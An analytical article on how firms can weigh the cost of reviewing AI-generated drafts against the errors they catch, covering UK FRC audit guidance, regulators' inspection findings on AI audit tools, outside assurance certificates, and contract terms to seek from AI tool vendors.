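Careful review can use up much of the time a tool saves. Lijo reanalyses figures from GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark of professional tasks. An expert needed 404 minutes on average to do a task and 109 minutes to review a draft, while GPT-5 wrote a draft in about 4.5 minutes. Even if every draft were perfect, an expert who reviewed them all would work about 3.6 times as fast as she would alone. If she had to redo every draft that was not better than her own work (61% of them), she would work 1.12 times as fast and save about 44 minutes per task. Newer models should produce fewer drafts that need redoing, but a better draft doesn't by itself make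 reading quicker.

Tools sometimes slow their users down. In a trial of GPT-4 that Lijo also cites, physicians who used the model scored 6.5% higher on patient-care decisions but took about two minutes longer per case.

To weigh time against errors, Lijo divides the minutes saved per task by the extra errors per task. On the task that misled GPT-4, consultants with the prompting overview saved an average of 11.5 minutes and gave 0.245 more wrong answers each, or about 47 minutes saved per extra wrong answer. The tool therefore saved time overall only if someone could find and undo a wrong answer in less than 47 minutes, which few clients could do with a bad investment.

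A firm can do a similar calculation for its own review. Suppose comparing a claim with its source takes four minutes, so checking all 300 claims in a report takes 20 hours. If 7.5% of the claims are wrong and the reviewer catches 70% of those, she finds about 16 errors, or one every 76 minutes. Checking every claim is worthwhile if a missed error would take more than 76 minutes to fix later. If only 1% of the claims were wrong, finding each error would take about 9.5 hours. In that case, the firm might check every claim behind a high-risk finding, where an error would do the most harm, and a random sample of the rest.

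Lijo also derives the error rate below which checking stops being worthwhile. Say that an error takes κ minutes of checking to find on average, and that a draft contains one with probability q. The first minute of checking then finds it with a probability of about q/κ. Finding it saves c − R minutes, where c is the later cost of a missed error and R is the cost of repairing it now. Checking therefore pays only if q is greater than:

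q† = κ / (c − R)

With κ at 5 minutes, R at 10 and c at 600, the threshold is 0.85%. To show with 95% confidence that a tool's error rate is below this, the firm would have to check 352 drafts of the same kind and find no errors. The firm would have to start again after an update to the tool.

The model predicts that, above the threshold, a reviewer who knows the tool's true error rate and minimises total cost will check a better tool less. The predicted share of drafts that go out with an error stays at 0.85% whether the tool is wrong 5% or 20% of the time, so an improved tool makes the work faster but not more accurate. Lijo has not tested this prediction on people, and it assumes at most one error per draft and no false alarms. A firm can measure how much its reviewers check before and after an upgrade to see whether they have started to check less.

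## What audit regulators require and what they have found

Auditors of company accounts must be able to justify relying on their tools, and regulators inspect how they justify it. Buyers of advisory tools can copy the checks listed in the regulators' documents, and the inspections show which of these checks large audit firms carry out.

### What is binding and what is guidance

Two binding standards apply in the UK. The quality management standard, ISQM (UK) 1, requires audit firms to set objectives for how they obtain, develop, maintain and use technology. The documentation standard, ISA (UK) 230, requires them to record AI tools on the audit file, according to the FRC's *AI in Audit* (2025). Neither standard sets an accuracy level for a tool.

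The FRC's guidance of March 2026 isn't binding. The FRC's press release, *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026), says the guidance codifies good practice and does not respond to known failures, and that the human auditor remains accountable. A firm that skips one of the suggested tests breaks no rule, but it can face enforcement action if it relies on a false finding. Clyde & Co's *Financial Reporting Council Annual Enforcement Review 2026* (2026) reports that insufficient evidence and a lack of scepticism recur in the FRC's concluded investigations.

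The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board, whose standards the UK adapts, published the first of four guides on AI tools in November 2026. Grant Thornton Malta's *AI And Technology In Audit* (2026) notes that this guide creates no new requirements either. The fourth guide, on monitoring tools after deployment, is due in 2027.

These documents cover audits, so a company that buys an advisory tool to review its own contracts has to get the same protections from the vendor.

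### Certifying a tool for one use

In the FRC's guidance, certification is an audit firm's internal process for confirming that a tool works as intended for a stated use. Certifying a tool to summarise board minutes doesn't certify it to find unsigned payments, even if the same model does both. A firm can define uses broadly to run fewer certifications, but each one then takes more work.

The firm evaluates the tool's inputs and design, and tests its output. The tests carry extra weight because the firm usually can't examine the model's training data or internal logic. The guidance lists four kinds of test case, which the table applies to the payments ledger:

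| Kind of case | Example |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | A ledger in the usual format, with three unsigned payments |
| Edge | A ledger for a year in which the signature threshold changed in July |
| Diverse | Ledgers from a charity, a bank and a builder |
| Known weakness | A file without the ledger, to see whether the tool makes confident claims about payments anyway |

The guidance suggests structured marking criteria, because many results will be qualitative, but it doesn't say how many cases to run.

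The firm may recertify a tool after a fixed period, an observed fault, a material change in use, a relevant change in standards or policies, or an update that materially changes the tool's performance. The last trigger is hard to apply because the firm has to test an updated tool to learn whether its performance has changed. Between certifications, the guidance suggests monitoring the quality and consistency of the output, patterns of failure, and the effect on audits.

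### How much error the guidance allows

The guidance sets no numerical error tolerance, leaving the number and seriousness of acceptable errors to professional judgement. It calls for more human review when more risk remains after design, testing and training. Ramana McConnon, the FRC's head of assurance technology, said in a talk that a firm planning very thorough review can probably accept more errors in testing, and vice versa. The audit software company DataSnipper summarised the talk in *FRC's AI Guidance for Audit, Explained*.

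A buyer can put numbers on this trade-off. Suppose she wants no more than 2% of the claims that pass review to be wrong, and her reviewer also wrongly marks 5% of sound claims:

| Reviewer's detection rate | Highest acceptable error rate before review |
|---|---|
| 90% | 16% |
| 70% | 6.1% |
| 50% | 3.7% |
| 20% | 2.4% |
| No review | 2.0% |

A firm that assumes reviewers catch 90% of errors when they catch only 50% would accept a tool that makes more than four times as many errors as the firm should allow. Under the guidance, unreliable review may justify stricter rules on a tool's use, but the guidance gives no method for measuring how reliable review is. A firm could measure the detection rate by planting errors in draft reports and counting how many the reviewers catch.

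The FRC also allows a higher risk of error if the tool reduces the overall risk of a wrong audit opinion by more than the alternative would. In the ledger of 400 payments, an auditor who checks a random 40 without making a mistake has only a 27% chance of seeing at least one of the three unsigned ones. A tool that reads all 400 and has a 20% chance of missing each unsigned one will find at least one 99% of the time if its misses are independent, and 80% of the time if it always misses all three together. The tool is better in both cases, provided it doesn't raise more false alarms than the auditor can check.

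### The board-minutes example

The guidance describes a hypothetical tool that summarises a company's board minutes so that auditors can concentrate on the parts relevant to risk. The tool first divides the minutes into segments with fixed identifiers. It then summarises each meeting, looks for themes across all the meetings, and combines the results. Looking across meetings matters because one late loan repayment may look trivial, but three in a year suggest that the company is short of cash.

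Specialists write the prompts in advance, instructing the model to include any matter whose relevance is unclear, add nothing that isn't in the minutes, and cite the segment behind each statement. An auditor who wants to change a prompt can consult a central team. This control keeps the tool auditors use close to the one the firm tested.

The firm tests the tool on minutes from companies of different sizes and sectors, and improves the prompts when it finds faults. The firm doesn't demand perfect accuracy, because its rules also require the auditor to read the minutes herself. Without that requirement, it would tolerate fewer errors. It considers whether a more complex tool could make full reading unnecessary, but doubts that current models are consistent enough.

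An auditor who reads the minutes can notice omissions. The tool then saves little reading time, so its main benefit is helping the auditor focus.

The auditor looks more closely at the cited passages when a statement conflicts with her understanding of the company or affects her risk assessment. This makes her more likely to miss a false statement that matches her expectations, as statements from the model's prior often do. She could reduce this risk by also checking a random sample of the unsurprising statements.

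Daniel Clark, who chairs the technology board of the accountancy body ICAEW, was disappointed that the guidance discusses automation bias in only one paragraph, according to ICAEW's *How helpful is FRC’s guidance on generative and agentic AI?* (2026). The term appears elsewhere, including in this example, but mostly in reminders to be aware of the bias.

The FRC's contract-review example relies much more on testing, because by default nobody checks how the tool classified each contract. The firm includes deliberately ambiguous contracts in its tests to see whether the tool refers them to a person.

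### What the FRC found at the largest firms

The FRC's *Thematic Review* (2025) examined how BDO, Deloitte, EY, Forvis Mazars, KPMG and PwC certify automated audit tools. The firms supplied the information in 2024, when these tools mostly used conventional data analysis, with some machine learning. The firms then used generative AI mainly for chatbots and other productivity aids. The FRC relied on the firms' answers, their documents and a small sample of tools, so the review describes the firms' procedures but doesn't assess how accurate the tools are.

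| Practice | Firms out of six |
|---|---|
| A process for certifying tools before use | 6 |
| Tests of whether the output is reliable | 6 |
| The tool's limitations stated in the certification form | 2 |
| Yearly confirmation by the tool's owner that nothing requires recertification | 2 |
| Recertification at least every three years | 1 |
| Formal monitoring of the tools' effect on audit quality | 0 |

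The firms tested tools before release but did not measure whether audits improved afterwards. When they monitored tools, they mostly counted the teams using the more popular ones, typically for licensing. They usually recertified a tool only if its owner noticed a relevant change. Some older tools had never been formally certified, although the firms said they had tested them before introducing them.

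KPMG UK's head of audit quality, Emily Jefferis, replied that AI's effect on audit quality is "a subjective matter" and that the firm carefully monitors adoption, according to Accountancy Age's *Big accountancy firms fail to monitor AI's impact on audit quality* (2025). Some of that effect is subjective, such as whether an auditor challenged a valuation hard enough, but whether a tool found three unsigned payments is a matter of fact. Adoption figures don't show whether it found them, because a tool that every team uses may still miss the same fault in every audit.

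The FRC's *Annual Review of Audit Quality 2026* reports that some firms now use generative AI to carry out audit procedures and write documentation. Inspectors saw only limited use in the past year's audits, partly because inspections lag about a year behind, as McConnon explained. The FRC plans to review how the largest firms control and monitor generative AI, which could show whether those firms have begun to measure its effects.

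A firm can measure some of these effects by running a tool alongside a normal audit. KPMG did this in 2026, using more than 100 AI agents to review the accounts of a FTSE 250 company, according to The Irish Times' *AI asked ‘better questions’ than KPMG accountants in pilot audit of effectiveness* (2026). KPMG did not rely on the agents' findings. Its UK head of audit, Cath Burnet, said the agents sometimes asked better questions than the accountants, but that a person had to step in when one agent failed to match a set of regulations to the company's documents.

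These remarks are weak evidence of reliability because they come from a firm that hopes to sell AI-based audits and they include no error rates. Staff also gave the agents information from previous audits, so some of the agents' insights may have come from earlier human work. It would be more informative to list every finding from both audits, have experts check each one without knowing which audit it came from, and report what each audit missed.

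### Inspections and surveys elsewhere

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects the auditors of US-listed companies, provides less direct evidence. Its 2024 *Generative AI Spotlight* draws on conversations with several audit firms and companies, not on inspections. According to CalCPA's *AI standard setting regulation in audit part 1*, the Spotlight found that firms used generative AI mostly for administration and research. CalCPA adds that the PCAOB's amendments on technology-assisted analysis don't specifically cover AI or how firms govern it.

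The largest US firms' inspection results have improved. KPMG's deficiency rate, the share of inspected audits with serious faults, fell from 20% to 13%. This improvement shouldn't be credited to generative AI. EY's results, for instance, don't reflect the generative and agentic tools that it introduced in 2026. The inspections may also have become more lenient, which would lower deficiency rates even if the audits were no better. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) argues there is reason to suspect that the PCAOB is under pressure to overlook the largest firms' faults.

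Canada's audit regulator, the Canadian Public Accountability Board (CPAB), inspects how firms develop, certify, deploy and maintain automated tools. CPAB's *Technology in the Audit* says the regulator also monitors how these tools affect audit quality. The six UK firms were not formally monitoring this in 2024.

Internal auditors, who check their own organisation's controls, do work more like an advisory tool's. Help Net Security's *Most chief audit executives can't tell you what AI is worth yet* (2026) reports surveys by the research company Gartner. Of 743 respondents, 60% used AI to draft audit issues, ratings or reports, and 30% used it for audit testing. Of 142 heads of internal audit, 54% had not started to measure the value of their department's AI use. Those who had started may still not know how often the AI is wrong, since "value" can mean hours saved.

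### What outside assurance covers

Vendors often offer certificates and reports from independent assessors. These answer different questions:

| Evidence | What the assessor examines | What the buyer still has to test |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | Whether the organisation has the required processes for managing AI, such as risk assessment and monitoring | Whether the findings are correct |
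| SOC 2 report | Controls over the vendor's systems, such as who can change the software | Whether the findings are correct |
| Independent benchmark | The tool's answers to a set of test cases | Whether the results carry over to her own files and the current version |

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for AI management systems. It sets no maximum error rate for findings, so a vendor could hold the certificate while 7.5% of its tool's claims were wrong. The certificate is still a useful sign that records exist. If the standard requires a vendor to monitor its system, the buyer can ask to see the results.

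CPAB's *The use of artificial intelligence in the audit* (2024) advises audit firms that buy a ready-made tool to consider whether a SOC 2 report on its general IT controls is available. Such controls can prevent unauthorised changes to a prompt, but they don't ensure that the approved prompt is a good one.

Tests such as Vals AI's legal benchmarks measure the output itself. They are the most relevant of the three kinds of evidence if the tasks resemble the buyer's and vendors can't withdraw after seeing their scores. The FRC considers outside assurance valuable but notes that a firm may still test the tool for its own use.

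### What to ask for in a contract

The FRC's guidance gives buyers little help with vendors. Clark said that most AI tools in audit are features of existing products, and that he would have liked ideas on working with vendors to reduce risk. McConnon conceded that the guidance was too narrow in addressing developers, because most firms buy their tools.

The table turns the tests in the earlier sections into contract terms, with objections that a vendor might reasonably raise:

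| Term | Vendor's likely objection | Possible compromise |
|---|---|---|
| Each report names the versions of the model, tool and prompts, and the reasoning setting | The prompts are trade secrets, and the provider may retire a model | Version numbers instead of the prompts' text, and prompt notice of any retirement |
| The vendor gives 30 days' notice of changes to the model, prompts or search | Security fixes can't wait, and providers may change their servers without telling the vendor | Same-day notice of urgent fixes and of any provider change the vendor detects |
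| The buyer receives the inputs, retrieved passages, drafts and final output of every run | The logs reveal how the product works | An independent third party holds the logs and releases them in a dispute |
| The buyer may submit test cases without identifying them | Runs cost money, and the provider's terms may restrict benchmarking | A yearly allowance of runs, with the provider's permission obtained in advance |
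| The vendor supplies its raw test results, with each case, output and mark | The cases contain other clients' data, and sharing the answers spoils the test | Counts for each type of task, and an independent expert's inspection of the cases |
| The vendor corrects reports and refunds fees if errors exceed a limit | The vendor can't control bad scans or how the client uses a report | The limit covers only errors where the files contained legible evidence |

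If the vendor won't accept all six, the buyer should prioritize the test cases, which let her measure the tool herself, and the logs, which help explain a false finding. Notice of changes is less important because a monitoring routine can detect many unannounced changes.

A remedy for errors will probably be the hardest contract term to obtain. The law firm DAC Beachcroft thinks liability for errors in AI-assisted audits is unlikely to shift from auditors to technology providers, and expects providers to exclude that liability in their standard terms. No court has yet tested this. A buyer who leaves the remedy to be negotiated later may recover little, as when Deloitte refunded about 22% of its fee in Australia.

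The clause also has to allow for chance. Suppose the parties agree on a limit of 5% wrong claims, and an independent expert checks 200 claims drawn at random from many reports. If the vendor had to pay whenever the expert found more than 10 errors, a tool exactly at the limit would trigger the clause about 42% of the time, and the vendor would be right to refuse those terms. If the vendor had to pay only for 16 or more errors, that tool would trigger the clause about 4% of the time, while a tool with 10% wrong claims would still trigger it about 86% of the time.

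If the contract limited only wrong claims, the vendor would benefit from making the tool report less. The contract should therefore also set a minimum detection rate for planted defects and a maximum false-alarm rate on clean controls.
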